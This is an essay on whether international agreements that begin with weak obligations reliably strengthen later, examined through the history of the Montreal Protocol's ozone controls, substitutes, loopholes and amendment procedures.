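# Starting Weak and Strengthening Later: A Strategy for International Technology Agreements

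## What it means to start weak and strengthen later

Some international agreements begin with modest obligations and include procedures for tightening them later. Negotiators use this approach when they want strong limits on something dangerous but cannot get enough governments to accept them. The best-known example is the 1987 Montreal Protocol, which restricts chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Many people regard it as the most successful environmental treaty ever, according to the World Meteorological Organization's notice *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*. In November 2026 the Ozone Secretariat, the UN office that services the treaty, reported that countries had phased out 99.5% of ozone-depleting substances.

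The controls of 1987 would not have produced that result. Governments agreed to halve their production and consumption of CFCs, the main group of chemicals at fault, and to freeze halons, a related group used in fire extinguishers. *Are there controls on the production of ozone-depleting substances?*, a guide from the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), gives scientists' projections of what would have happened if governments had stopped there. The projections use equivalent effective stratospheric chlorine (EESC), a combined measure of the chlorine and bromine available to destroy ozone. Under the 1987 rules, EESC still rises, though more slowly than it would have with no treaty. The same is true under the stricter rules of 1990. The 1992 rules are the first under which EESC is projected to start falling.

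The most admired environmental treaty began with limits too weak to stop the problem it addressed from growing. Whether other negotiators should start the same way depends on why stronger rules followed.

### The ozone layer and CFCs

Ozone is a form of oxygen with three atoms per molecule instead of the usual two. About 90% of it is in the stratosphere, which begins 10 to 15 kilometres above the ground. If all the ozone in the atmosphere were brought down to the surface and spread over the globe, it would form a layer about three millimetres thick, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *20 Questions and Answers*. This small amount absorbs most of the sun's UV-B, the ultraviolet light that raises the risk of skin cancer and cataracts and damages plants.

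CFCs, or chlorofluorocarbons, are manufactured compounds of chlorine, fluorine and carbon. They are cheap, nontoxic and nonflammable, and manufacturers used them in refrigerators, air conditioners, spray cans and insulating foam. They are also very stable, which made them useful but makes them harmful. They react with almost nothing in the lower atmosphere and rain does not wash them out, so they drift up to the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light breaks them apart and frees their chlorine. A single chlorine atom can destroy thousands of ozone molecules. The main ozone-depleting gases have atmospheric lifetimes of about one to a hundred years.

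Because the gases last so long, their effect depends on the stock in the air, which responds slowly to cuts in emissions. The yearly change in the stock is roughly E − S/τ, where E is the year's emissions, S is the stock and τ is the lifetime of the gas. With a lifetime of 100 years, natural processes remove about 1% of the stock each year, and the stock grows as long as emissions exceed that amount. Halving emissions therefore slows the growth, but reverses it only if emissions were less than twice the rate of removal before the cut.

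For the ozone over Antarctica to recover, chlorine levels had to fall back to two parts per billion, not just stop rising. In *The Case of the Montreal Protocol*, chief US negotiator Richard Benedick (2005) told the US Senate that chlorine there had tripled from its natural level of 0.6 parts per billion with no visible effect on ozone. Past about two parts per billion, the ozone began to collapse every spring. By the late 1980s the level was three parts per billion and rising, and studies indicated that holding it steady would make the Antarctic loss permanent.

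### The strategy and its three claims

The start-weak strategy is to agree first on modest obligations, with procedures meant to tighten them later. Megumi Seki, then acting head of the Ozone Secretariat, said in an interview that UN ozone officials sometimes call this the "start and strengthen" approach (Mongabay, *Ever evolving Montreal Protocol a model for environmental treaties*, 2021). Seki's predecessor, Tina Birmpili, similarly recounts in *Montreal Protocol at 30* (2018) that the Montreal Protocol started modestly, governments learned by doing and grew more confident, and the list of chemicals they had agreed to phase out eventually reached nearly 100.

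As history this is accurate. As advice to other negotiators, "start and strengthen" depends on three separate claims:

1. Governments can reach a modest agreement at a time when they cannot reach a strong one.
2. The procedures in the modest agreement make later tightening easier than it would otherwise be.
3. Tightening then happens because of the first agreement, and would not have happened as soon without it.

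For ozone, the claim that only a modest deal was available looks solid. Benedick recalls that governments in Europe, Japan and the Soviet Union adamantly opposed CFC controls, so they seem unlikely to have signed a ban in 1987. The European Community, then twelve countries, led the resistance. It followed its chemical companies' position so closely that the Americans once found an official EC instruction drafted on a French manufacturer's letterhead.

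People who worked on the treaty mainly emphasize its procedures. Benedick says its designers deliberately made it a dynamic process, in which expert panels would narrow the uncertainties and governments would adjust the controls to match. Richard Smith, who led the US side in the 1990 round of tightening, credits the success to the process that the 1987 agreement set in motion rather than to the agreement itself (Smith 2010, *Climate Change Negotiations*).

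The claim about cause is much harder to establish, because other things changed after 1987. Six months after the signing, an international scientific panel reported that ozone had already thinned over North America, Europe, the Soviet Union, China and Japan. Benedick himself attributes the major revisions to such evidence. The panels and review meetings may have made later talks smoother, but governments frightened by the evidence might have phased out CFCs without them.

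The tightening wasn't assured when governments signed, either. In an October 2026 interview with the Ozone Secretariat, Seki, who joined the UN's ozone staff in 1988, recalled that nobody knew then whether countries would keep working together.

### Some treaty vocabulary

A framework convention is a treaty that sets aims and institutions and leaves specific obligations to later treaties, called protocols. The framework convention for ozone is the Vienna Convention of 1985. Its 26 original signatories promised to take appropriate measures, do research and exchange information, but they accepted no limits on any chemical. IISD's *Healing the Ozone Layer Through Diplomacy* recounts that this disappointed many people at the time. The limits came two years later, in the Montreal Protocol. In *We Solved the Ozone Hole Problem 40 Years Ago*, an article from the Geneva science-diplomacy foundation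 GESDA, the environmental diplomacy scholar Adil Najam describes a new convention as an "empty shell" that protocols later fill.

The method is older than the ozone treaties. Mediterranean countries used it in the Barcelona Convention of 1976, which they followed with agreements on dumping, oil spills and industrial discharge. European governments cut the pollutants behind acid rain through a series of protocols from 1985. By 2000, public health specialists wanted to use the method for tobacco. Taylor and Bettcher, in *WHO Framework Convention on Tobacco Control*, described it as legally binding and incremental. Joossens, in *From public health to international law*, gave its premise as the idea that dividing obligations into smaller, more manageable pieces advances the overall goal.

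Joossens also observed that most framework treaties divide their protocols by theme. For tobacco, one protocol might cover smuggling, requiring serial numbers on every pack and licences for every trader, and another might cover advertising. The start-weak strategy requires limits to tighten, which can happen within a single protocol. The convention-and-protocol form does not guarantee this, because a convention can add protocols on new subjects for decades while each one stays weak.

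Two further terms describe how much an agreement achieves. Depth is how much more it makes states do than they would have done without it. The United States and some Nordic countries had already banned CFCs in most spray cans before the 1987 talks, so a treaty that banned only those sprays would have had almost no depth for them, but a good deal of depth for countries that still allowed the sprays. Breadth is how many of the states that matter take part. A CFC treaty without the European Community would have left out some of the world's largest producers, and one without India or China would have left out countries where production was about to grow. An Indian diplomat told Benedick early on that the issue was a "rich man's problem".

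Depth also helps clarify what "weak" means. Benedick calls the 1987 text of the Montreal Protocol a strong control treaty, which is fair if strength means depth, since the treaty imposed real costs on industries whose governments had resisted any controls. It was fairly deep but still weak compared with what the ozone layer needed. The Vienna Convention had no controls at all, so lessons from Montreal may not carry over to agreements that begin the way Vienna did.

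A self-enforcing agreement is one that each member prefers to join and obey without being compelled. No world police can enforce treaties between governments, so treaties that work mostly have to be self-enforcing. Members of the Montreal Protocol restrict trade in the controlled chemicals with countries outside it, and richer members pay poorer ones the extra cost of switching to substitutes. Both measures give a poor country that imports its refrigerants a reason to join. If an agreement starts weak and is strengthened later, members must still prefer to stay after each new limit.

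### Other ways to proceed

Three alternatives resemble the start-weak strategy or compete with it. They differ most clearly in what happens if governments stop agreeing after the first deal. Under a start-weak agreement, the weak limits stay in force.

Under a fixed schedule of rising cuts, by contrast, limits tighten even if governments never negotiate again. In the Kigali Amendment of 2016, governments extended the Montreal Protocol to HFCs, which industry had adopted as substitutes for CFCs and which turned out to be powerful greenhouse gases. According to the timetable Birmpili sets out, most developed countries agreed to cut their HFC use by 10% in 2019, 40% in 2024, 70% in 2029, 80% in 2034 and 85% in 2036. The first cut is small, but governments committed to all five at once. The drawback is that the final limit can be no stricter than what governments will accept at the start, when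 they know least about the costs. Real treaties mix the two methods. The 1987 cut had a deadline about a decade away, and the Kigali schedule was a late addition to a treaty that started weak.

A strict-first agreement begins with tight limits and loosens them when stated conditions are met. A strict-first ozone treaty would have banned CFCs in 1987 and allowed a particular use again once manufacturers had shown that no substitute existed. The present rules do a little of this by allowing exemptions from the phase-out for some critical uses. If talks stall, the strict limits remain, which is attractive where a mistake would be irreversible. But a strict-first agreement is hard to get signed, because it requires at the outset the concession that opponents of CFC controls were refusing to make.

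The last alternative is to wait for a strong deal. With CFCs, the harm from waiting is easy to see, since each year's emissions added gas that would stay in the air for decades. Still, a weak agreement may reduce the pressure for further action, because governments can tell voters they have dealt with the problem, and new evidence may strengthen the position of negotiators who hold out. In the ozone case, new evidence would have given anyone who refused to sign in September 1987 a much stronger bargaining position by March 1988, although a breakdown in Montreal might also have damaged later talks.

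### What "reliably" would require

One success is not enough to show that weak starts reliably lead to strong controls. Judging that requires counting all the agreements that started weak, including the failures. Ten successes would be an excellent record out of twelve weak starts but a poor one out of a hundred.

Treaties that stayed weak are harder to find, because few anniversary articles are written about them. Much of the favourable testimony about the Montreal Protocol comes from people who negotiated it or ran its secretariat. Benedick, Smith, Birmpili and Seki know the case as well as anyone, but none of them set out to count the treaties that stayed weak. The academics in GESDA's article are more guarded. They can name other efforts that worked, including the one on acid rain, but according to the article, most experts see ozone as a fortunate case whose success has rarely been repeated.

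A count also requires deciding how weak a treaty must be at the start, how many years it has to strengthen before it counts as stuck, and whether any tightening qualifies or only enough to deal with the problem. The ozone controls had already succeeded by 1990 if any tightening qualifies, but not if it had to be enough to deal with the problem, because equivalent effective stratospheric chlorine (EESC) was still on course to rise.

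The other requirement is a comparison with what states would have done anyway. Peter Haas, a political scientist, thinks the Barcelona Convention worked well, since pollution in the Mediterranean has stayed roughly constant while the population and economy along its shores kept growing. His argument assumes that pollution would have risen without the convention, and it fails if national laws or cleaner technology would have held pollution steady regardless.

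For ozone, the usual comparison is NOAA's scenario with no treaty, which illustrates the danger well but is a poor guide to what the treaty caused. In that scenario, emissions of all the damaging gases grow by 3% a year, and EESC reaches nearly ten times its 1980 level by the mid-2050s. This assumes that no government would have acted alone even as the damage became obvious, although several had already begun to. A fairer comparison is a world in which the same governments learned in March 1988 that the ozone layer was thinning over their own cities and had no treaty to revise. Some of them would almost certainly have cut CFCs further. The claim that the 1987 agreement caused the phase-out depends on how many would have done so, and how much later than they did under the treaty.

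## How the ozone controls grew from 1985 to 1999

Governments reached seven agreements on the ozone layer between 1985 and 1999. The first committed them only to research and cooperation. By the last, every major group of long-lived ozone-depleting chemicals had a limit or a phase-out date in both rich and developing countries.

The limits apply to each country's production and consumption. According to NOAA, the treaty defines consumption as production plus imports minus exports, so a country with no chemical factories still has to cut its consumption. Developing countries that consume less than 0.3 kilograms per person a year get later deadlines.

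The table below lists the main obligations. Besides CFCs and halons, it includes the solvents carbon tetrachloride and methyl chloroform; methyl bromide, a fumigant for soil and crops; and HCFCs, which are similar to CFCs but contain hydrogen, and which industry adopted as substitutes.

| Meeting | What governments agreed | What was new |
|---|---|---|
| Vienna, 1985 | Research and exchange of information, with no cuts | A framework for later protocols |
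| Montreal, 1987 | A 50% cut in CFCs by 1998 and a freeze on halons | The first binding limits |
| London, 1990 | A phase-out of the most damaging substances by 2000 in developed countries and 2010 in developing ones | Phase-out instead of a cut, and limits on carbon tetrachloride and methyl chloroform |
| Copenhagen, 1992 | A phase-out of CFCs, halons, carbon tetrachloride and methyl chloroform by 1996 in developed countries | Earlier dates, and the first limits on HCFCs and methyl bromide |
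| Vienna, 1995 | A phase-out of methyl bromide by 2010 in developed countries | The first limits on HCFCs and methyl bromide in developing countries |
| Montreal, 1997 | A phase-out of methyl bromide by 2005 in developed countries and 2015 in developing ones | Earlier dates, and licences for imports and exports |
| Beijing, 1999 | Limits on HCFC production and a ban on bromochloromethane, a minor solvent | Wider coverage |

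The deadlines for CFCs moved fastest. In 1987 governments agreed to halve production and consumption by 1998. In London they agreed to phase out CFCs entirely. In Copenhagen in 1992, the developed countries moved their phase-out deadline from 2000 to 1996, two years before the original deadline for the 50% cut.

After 1992 the developed countries had little left to concede on CFCs, and the meetings turned to other gases and other countries, where progress was slower. The treaty's rules also made it harder to add a gas than to change the deadline for one already covered. Changing the controls on a covered gas takes an adjustment, which binds every member at once. Adding a gas takes an amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it. An earlier deadline for CFCs therefore applied to all members, while limits on HCFCs spread country by country. WMO's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone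 Depletion* (2022) lists an adjustment at every meeting from 1990 to 1999 and an amendment at all of them except Vienna.

Membership also grew during this period and afterward. The Protocol took effect in 1989, and in 2009 it became the first environmental treaty that every country had ratified. It now has 198 parties.

### What each step did to the projections

A list of obligations doesn't show whether they were enough. For that, scientists convert all the gases into the single measure introduced earlier, equivalent effective stratospheric chlorine (EESC). In simplified form, the calculation is:

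EESC(t) = Σ fᵢ × (Clᵢ + α × Brᵢ) × cᵢ(t − d)

For each gas i, c is the concentration near the ground and d is the time the air takes to rise to the relevant part of the stratosphere. Cl and Br are the numbers of chlorine and bromine atoms in each molecule, and f is the fraction of molecules that have broken apart by the time they get there. The factor α accounts for bromine's greater effect, since a bromine atom destroys roughly 60 times as much ozone as a chlorine atom. A halon molecule with one bromine atom thus counts for about 20 times as much as a molecule of CFC-11, which has three chlorine atoms, if both break up equally. Halons were therefore worth freezing in 1987, although industry made much less of them than of CFCs.

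In the NOAA projections described earlier, EESC keeps rising under the 1987 and 1990 rules, and the Copenhagen rules are the first under which it declines. Each projection assumes that everyone complied with that version of the treaty and that governments adopted no later one. In the scenario with no treaty, the harmful ultraviolet light reaching the ground roughly doubles by mid-century.

Governments agreed in London to end CFCs altogether, but they gave developing countries until 2010 to finish. They also set no limits on HCFCs or methyl bromide, so growth in those gases could offset the fall in CFCs. These gaps probably explain the surprising result for 1990. If so, the longer list of gases adopted in Copenhagen was as important as the earlier dates.

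These projections rank the steps by what the rules required, not by what they caused. The emission estimates behind them were made in 2007, with hindsight. Actual total emissions peaked in 1987, two years before the Protocol took effect and eleven years before the 50% cut was due. Companies were cutting sooner than the first rules required, perhaps because they expected tighter rules or had other reasons to switch. The rising line for the 1987 treaty shows the most that companies could lawfully have emitted under it, and actual emissions would probably have been lower even if governments had never met again.

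### The fall in emissions and the slow recovery

Between 1987 and 2022, emissions of ozone-depleting substances from human activities fell by almost 80%. This figure weights each gas by its ozone depletion potential, which is how much ozone it destroys compared with the same mass of CFC-11. At their peak, these emissions were about ten times natural emissions, so an 80% fall still leaves them at about twice the natural level.

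The amount of ozone-depleting gases in the air has fallen much less. According to WMO, the chlorine entering the stratosphere peaked at 3,660 parts per trillion in 1993 and had fallen 11.5% to 3,240 by 2020. Bromine peaked in 1999 and has fallen by 14.5%. Equivalent effective stratospheric chlorine (EESC) combines the two and allows for the time the gases take to rise. It peaked in 1998, and scientists expect it to return around 2066 to its 1980 value, the usual benchmark for the period before the ozone hole. WMO estimates that EESC over Antarctica has fallen roughly a third of the way back to its level before the hole appeared since about 2000.

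WMO expects ozone itself to return to 1980 values around 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 on average elsewhere. The treaty is only partly responsible for the earlier dates, because carbon dioxide also raises ozone levels by cooling the upper stratosphere and changing its circulation. So far, measurements show ozone increasing in the upper stratosphere and over Antarctica, but they show no sign of recovery in the lower stratosphere outside the polar regions. Models that simulate a small recovery there disagree with the observations.

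These dates come from the 2022 assessment. According to NOAA's web page *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026), the executive summary of the next assessment has been published, the full report is due at the end of 2026, and an update of the guide that contains the EESC projections should follow in early 2027. In November 2026 scientists at NOAA and NASA still expected the ozone layer to recover later this century.

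### The cost of the weak years

Delay was expensive because the gases last so long. CFCs have no natural source, so once emissions stop, the time their stock takes to fall from a peak S₀ to a safe level S* is

T = τ × ln(S₀/S*)

where τ is the lifetime of the gas. Suppose a delay in controls lets the peak rise by 10%. Recovery then takes longer by τ × ln(1.1), or about 0.095τ. For CFC-12, whose lifetime is a little over 100 years, that comes to nearly ten extra years. For a gas with a lifetime of five years it comes to about six months.

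By the same arithmetic, about 70% of the CFC-12 that escaped in 1990, when the controls were weak, is still in the air in 2026, and nearly half will be there in 2066.

The treaty also limits new production but not the chemicals already in use. Refrigerators, air conditioners, insulating foams and fire extinguishers hold large stores of CFCs and halons, called banks, which leak for decades after production ends. Each further year of production added to the banks as well as to the air. In a NOAA scenario where all emissions of controlled substances, from banks and every other source, stop in 2023, EESC returns to its 1980 value about ten years sooner than it otherwise would.

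According to Benedick, chlorine over Antarctica was at three parts per billion in the late 1980s. According to WMO, chlorine entering the stratosphere in 2020 was still at 3.24 parts per billion, after 27 years of decline. The two figures don't measure quite the same thing, but the decline up to 2020 seems to have done little more than undo the growth that followed the signing.

Large ozone holes therefore still form when the weather favours them. WMO (2026) reported that the 2025 hole was the fourth or fifth weakest since 1992. The next one was the seventh largest in 48 years of monitoring. NOAA (2026) attributes its size to an unusually strong polar vortex, the ring of wind that traps very cold air over Antarctica. At its largest, the hole covered 27.1 million square kilometres, about 90% of the record set in 2000. Paul Newman, who long led NASA's ozone research, estimated that it could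 have been about 3.5 million square kilometres larger if ozone-depleting substances had stayed at their peak, which is a modest benefit from a quarter of a century of falling chlorine.

Probably only a small part of this should count against the decision to start weak. Most of the CFCs in the air in 1987 had been released before any agreement was signed, and the banks would have kept leaking even under an immediate ban. A ban also wasn't an available option. Compared with no agreement, the 1987 treaty reduced the damage from the beginning.

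The weak start did less damage because the weak phase was so short. Governments replaced the 50% cut with a phase-out within three years, and within five they had rules strong enough to bring chlorine down. Each extra year under the earlier rules would have lengthened the recovery. For a long-lived pollutant, then, the harm from a weak start depends heavily on how long the rules stay weak, which nobody can know when the agreement is signed.

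### Substitutes that needed controls of their own

Controls on CFCs created a market for substitutes, and the first were HCFCs. Because HCFCs contain hydrogen, most of their molecules break up in the lower atmosphere before their chlorine can reach the ozone layer, and kilogram for kilogram they do 88 to 98% less damage to it than CFC-11. Governments allowed them as a transitional substitute. But HCFCs still carry some chlorine to the ozone layer, and using enough of them would have cancelled part of the gain from ending CFCs.

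Governments took 15 years to get from the first HCFC limits to the present schedule. They limited the gases in developed countries in 1992 and in developing ones in 1995. In 2007 they moved the phase-out about a decade earlier, so that nearly all production ended by 2020 in developed countries and must end by 2030 in developing ones.

The ozone treaty was making a climate problem worse by leading industry to adopt HFCs next, greenhouse gases that do almost no harm to ozone because they contain no chlorine or bromine. By 2016 HFC consumption was growing by 10 to 15% a year, a rate that doubles it every five to seven years. The Ozone Secretariat's *Kigali Amendment* (2026) identifies the need to replace CFCs and HCFCs as a main cause of this growth, along with the steady rise in the number of cooling appliances.

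Governments negotiated for seven years before agreeing on the Kigali Amendment in October 2016. Most developing countries took on their first limits in 2024, five years after developed countries, and a second group of developing countries starts in 2028. Their final cuts are 80 or 85%, depending on the group, and the last is due in 2047, sixty years after the signing in Montreal. The amendment's legal basis was the Vienna Convention of 1985, in which governments had promised to protect people and the environment from changes in the climate that affect the ozone layer. The convention set no limits itself, but 31 years later it proved useful for controlling a group of gases that hardly anyone was using in 1985.

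The early results are good. By October 2026, 175 of the 198 parties had ratified the amendment, and almost all had met their first targets. World production and consumption of HFCs peaked in 2023. The Ozone Secretariat cites projections that HFC emissions would have almost tripled between 2020 and 2050 without the amendment, and that the cuts will avoid up to 0.5°C of warming by 2100.

Each substitute was better for the ozone layer than the one before, so the gradual approach didn't fail here, but it did make the 1987 agreement much less complete than it looked. A limit on named chemicals pushes companies towards unrestricted ones, and governments then have to notice the new problem and negotiate again.

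### Emissions that escaped the rules

Some emissions were illegal. The worldwide phase-out of CFCs was due in 2010, but after 2012 more CFC-11 was entering the air than reported production and known banks could explain. Scientists traced a large fraction of the excess to eastern China. After the emissions became public, they fell. World emissions of CFC-11 were down to about 45,000 tonnes a year (±10,000) in 2019 and 2020, and WMO attributes about 60% of the fall to eastern China, with a wide margin of error.

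This episode did little lasting harm. According to NOAA, EESC is falling more slowly than scientists projected in 2007 mainly because of leaking banks and chemical manufacturing, and the unreported CFC-11 is a minor reason. The episode is more worrying as evidence about enforcement. WMO concludes in its assessment that scientists cannot tell whether all the unexpected emissions have stopped, because there are gaps in monitoring and uncertainty about the banks. There is a similar gap for HFC-23, a by-product of HCFC manufacture whose emissions are up to eight times as large as expected. The Ozone Secretariat reported that governments discussed adding monitoring stations, particularly in the Global South, at their meeting in November 2026, but could not agree on the arrangements for host countries and took no decision.

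Other emissions are legal because nobody has limited them. They include a group of chlorine gases that last less than six months in the air, the main one being dichloromethane, an industrial solvent. Concentrations of these gases are rising, and in the years to 2020 they offset about a seventh of the yearly decline in chlorine from the controlled substances. Delay does much less harm than it did with CFCs, because these gases would leave the air within a few years if governments decided to control them.

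The exemption for feedstocks is more serious. Feedstocks are chemicals, such as carbon tetrachloride, that factories use up in making other chemicals. Countries have to report how much they use, but the treaty doesn't limit it. Reimann, Western and colleagues (2026) explain that the exemption was based on the assumptions that only 0.5% of the feedstock produced would leak and that its use would decline. They find that typically 3.6% leaks, about seven times as much, and that use has been rising.

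According to MIT's *Regulatory loophole could delay ozone recovery years*, researchers calculated that the mid-latitude ozone layer would return to its 1980 state in 2065 if there were no leakage. With the 0.5% leakage that governments assumed, it would return in 2066, so under their assumption the exemption would delay recovery by only a year. With 3.6% leakage, it would return in 2073. Emissions of ozone-depleting substances would then stop falling around 2045 and would be down by only half by 2100.

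## How the ozone treaty reviews and tightens its own rules

Article 6 of the Montreal Protocol requires governments to review the evidence on a schedule, and Article 2(9) lets them change the ozone controls by a decision of their own meeting, without ratification. They have done so at seven meetings, from London in 1990 to Quito in 2018.

### From expert report to proposal

Article 6 requires governments to assess the controls at least every four years, starting in 1990. They convene expert panels at least a year before each assessment, and the panels have a year to report.

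At their first meeting, in 1989, governments set up four panels and listed their duties in *Terms of reference for the panels*, a document from the UN Environment Programme (UNEP), which houses the Ozone Secretariat. The first panel, made up of atmospheric scientists, was to report on polar ozone, worldwide trends and model predictions. The second covered effects on health, plants, aquatic life, air quality and materials. The third covered costs and benefits, and the fourth covered technology, with chapters on refrigeration, foams, solvents, aerosols and halons. The technology panel had to explore every option for phasing out ozone-depleting chemicals, although the treaty did not yet require a phase-out.

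The panels had to report ten months before the London meeting of June 1990, in about August 1989. A working group of the parties then merged the four reports and drafted recommendations, and the secretariat had to send the merged report to every government at least eight months before the meeting. Proposed adjustments had to reach governments at least six months before the meeting, so that they had time to study them. That left only about two months to turn the findings into formal proposals.

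The panels can't set limits themselves. According to UNEP's *The Technology and Economic Assessment Panel Primer*, the technology panel, which absorbed the economic one in 1990, presents information relevant to policy but doesn't recommend policy. It has about 20 members, roughly half from developing countries, and five committees of about 20 members each for particular industries and uses. Governments nominate the panel's members and appoint them for up to four years at a time. Members can't be current government representatives, and they take no instructions from governments or companies. They write their reports by consensus and must include minority views.

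### Adjusting a limit and adding a gas

An adjustment can change the official figure for how much ozone a listed gas destroys, or the scope, size or timing of the cuts. Under the current text of the *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1987), governments must first make every effort to reach consensus. If that fails, two thirds of the parties present and voting can adopt the change, if the vote also meets a second condition. The decision binds every party, including any that voted against it. It takes effect six months after the UN, which keeps the treaty's official records, notifies the parties.

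The second test has changed since 1987. The original wording, reproduced in the Republic of Vanuatu's *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer (Ratification) Act* (1994), required the two-thirds majority to represent at least half of the parties' total consumption of the controlled chemicals. A few large consumers could therefore block a change, and a country that cut its consumption lost voting weight. In UNEP's *The London Amendment* (1990), governments replaced this test with a requirement for separate majorities among developing parties and among the rest. Developing countries could now form a two-thirds majority on their own, so the new rule protects developed countries as well.

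Amendments, which add gases, also pass by a two-thirds vote but bind only the countries that ratify them. DeSombre (2000), in *The Experience of the Montreal Protocol*, finds it astonishing that scholars have written so little about the adjustment system, because the system uses neither of the usual methods of changing environmental treaties, which are to let states opt out of rules made by a commission or to require each state to ratify each change.

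Adjustments bind a country only on gases it has already agreed to control, so a country that had not ratified the London Amendment was not bound when governments later moved up the phase-out dates for methyl chloroform. Adjustments also can't change the treaty's definitions. In 1990, governments wrote the feedstock exemption, which could now delay the ozone layer's recovery by years, into the definition of "production". Closing that loophole would probably take an amendment, which would then have to wait for ratification.

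A government that loses a vote can still leave the treaty, so the procedure cannot bind it permanently. Under the London text, a party may withdraw on one year's notice once it has been subject to the first CFC limits for four years.

### The London package

Governments used both methods in London on the same day, which makes it easy to compare them.

| | Adjustments | Amendment |
|---|---|---|
| What changed | Limits on the CFCs and halons in the 1987 treaty | Limits on ten more CFCs, carbon tetrachloride and methyl chloroform; a fund for developing countries; the voting rule |
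| Who is bound | Every party | Parties that ratify |
| Adopted | 29 June 1990 | 29 June 1990 |
| In force | 7 March 1991 | 10 August 1992 |
| Time taken | 8 months | 25 months |

The amendment needed 20 ratifications and, even with them, could not take effect before January 1992. The adjustments took effect eight months after the meeting, on the date given in the Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1991). The required six-month wait begins with the UN's notice, which went out some weeks after the meeting. The same thing happened in 1995, when governments adopted adjustments on 7 December and the United Nations' *Adoption of Adjustments* (1996) gave 5 August 1996 as the date they would take effect.

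Adjustments took effect 17 months faster than an amendment, but in London this probably made little practical difference, because the first CFC cut in the new schedule was not due until January 1995, well after an amendment would have been in force. It mattered more that no party could avoid the new schedule by failing to ratify it.

The London adjustments also loosened one limit. The 1987 treaty required a 20% cut in CFCs from July 1993, but the new schedule dropped that step and kept a freeze until the larger cut of 1995. Governments can therefore use Article 2(9) to relax a limit as well as tighten one.

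Speed mattered much more in Copenhagen, where governments agreed in November 1992 that developed countries would cut CFCs by 75% and end halons by January 1994. According to the United Nations' *Montreal Protocol Handbook*, those adjustments became binding on all parties on 22 September 1993, three months before the deadline. If they had taken as long as the London Amendment, they would have come into force around the end of 1994, nearly a year after the deadline. Many governments began cutting before they were legally bound, but they could hardly have held the others to a date that was not yet binding.

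### Where the procedure falls short

Ratification is the most obvious weakness. DeSombre reports that by September 1999 the Protocol had 170 parties, of which 136 had ratified the London Amendment and 99 the Copenhagen Amendment, which added HCFCs and methyl bromide. The other 71 had no obligation to limit those gases, seven years after Copenhagen. The Montreal Amendment, then two years old, had 24 ratifications. According to the list of decisions that accompanies UNEP's *Decision III/1*, the parties took up ratification at every annual meeting from 1991 to 2014, and they have since resumed doing so with the Kigali Amendment.

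These counts give every country equal weight, so they don't show how much of the world's consumption was outside the rules. Governments also gave countries that had not ratified a reason to do so. Under the London Amendment, a country that has not accepted the limits on a gas counts as a non-party for trade in that gas, even if it belongs to the Protocol. Members must refuse to trade the gas with it.

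After a phase-out deadline, governments can still permit production for essential uses. In 1990 the exemption for halons applied only where no adequate alternative existed. The present text requires only that the parties agree a use is essential. The exemption could have become a large loophole, but in 1992 governments set up a procedure for judging applications. DeSombre notes that the reviewers rejected a number of them and that the parties upheld those decisions.

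The exemption works fairly well, I think it is fair to infer, because of where the burden lies.

If governments cannot agree, production continues before the phase-out date but stops after it, because any later production needs an exemption they have agreed to. Exemptions are probably harder to keep small for critical uses of methyl bromide, because farmers use the gas against many different pests and no single substitute works for all of them. Factories in developed countries could also keep making CFCs for developing countries after 1996, but had to cut this production to zero by 2010.

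The third weakness is that governments rely on consensus in practice. In London, many developed countries wanted to phase out CFCs by 1997. Hansard (1990), the record of the British Parliament, shows that a few days earlier the European Community wanted a phase-out by 1997, or at least before 2000. The meeting settled on 2000. UNEP's *Report of the Second Meeting of the Parties to the Montreal Protocol* (1990) records that governments adopted the package by consensus and that the European Commission's representative complained of having accepted it reluctantly. A group of governments then signed a separate declaration promising to phase out CFCs by 1997 at the latest.

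### The unused vote

Governments appear never to have used the fallback vote on an adjustment. The option could still matter, because it changes what a reluctant government can expect from holding out. Suppose nine countries would accept cuts of at most 30, 50, 60, 70, 80, 85, 90, 95 and 100%. If all nine must agree, the deepest cut they can adopt is 30%. If six votes are enough, they can adopt 70%, and the three most reluctant countries would do better to bargain for money or extra time than to refuse.

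The London result suggests that this pressure was limited. The countries that wanted a 1997 deadline accepted 2000 without forcing a vote. They may not have had enough votes, since they needed about 36 of the 54 parties present, together with half of all consumption. Or they may have thought it was not worth winning a vote if the losing countries then ignored the new limits or withdrew. The absence of a vote could mean that the threat of one worked or that nobody took it seriously, and the London outcome fits the second explanation at least as well as the first.

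### Whether the procedure caused the tightening

The order of events suggests that the review procedure was not the main reason governments first tightened the treaty. The finding that ozone was thinning over populated regions came out in March 1988, before the Protocol was in force and before its panels existed. According to UNEP's report on the London meeting, governments reached political agreement to strengthen the treaty at their first meeting, in Helsinki in 1989, where they also set up the panels. They had therefore decided to tighten the controls before the first assessment was written, and the panels mainly helped them decide how far and how fast.

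The 2018 article *Ozone and climate governance* challenges the wider belief that science drives policy and that a single international assessment is essential to it.

The formal ozone assessments came after the political decision, which supports the argument in *Ozone and climate governance*. The 1988 findings came before the decision, so the ozone case gives less support to that argument when applied to science in general.

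The European Community led the resistance to CFC controls in 1987, but three years later it wanted a faster phase-out than the London meeting would accept. Article 2(9) does not explain this reversal, which is the clearest example of the procedure's limits. Every government in London could use the same clause, and they settled on a deadline of 2000 because the most reluctant would go no further.

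The procedure made it easier for governments to act on what they agreed. They had a fixed date for the review, draft texts to work from and a way to bind all parties within months. The London adjustments also committed them to another review in 1992, two years sooner than Article 6 required, with the stated aim of speeding up the cuts, which they did in Copenhagen. Without these arrangements, the phase-out would probably still have happened, but later and with more countries outside it.

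### The technical committees

In *Fixing the Climate*, the law professor Charles Sabel and the political scientist David Victor present the Protocol as a success of "experimentalist" governance, in which people try out solutions locally, compare results and revise the common rules. Sabel sets out the argument in an interview also titled *Fixing the Climate* (Barbera and Sabel, 2023). They argue that the treaty worked because it organised the search for substitutes, and that people are wrong to attribute its success to settled science and rigid legal targets. In the late 1980s the science was still incomplete, and experts thought that with their best efforts they could find substitutes for about half of the products involved.

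The technical options committees, the technology panel's groups for particular industries, did most of this searching. *New Modes of Pluralist Global Governance* (de Burca, Keohane and Sabel, 2013) describes how they worked. Only users of the chemicals, regulators and standard setters could be formal members, a rule meant to reduce the risk of capture by the chemical companies. Producers still joined the investigations, which included plant visits and pilot projects. When a committee turned down a request for an essential-use exemption, it had to explain why and provide a guide to managing without the chemical.

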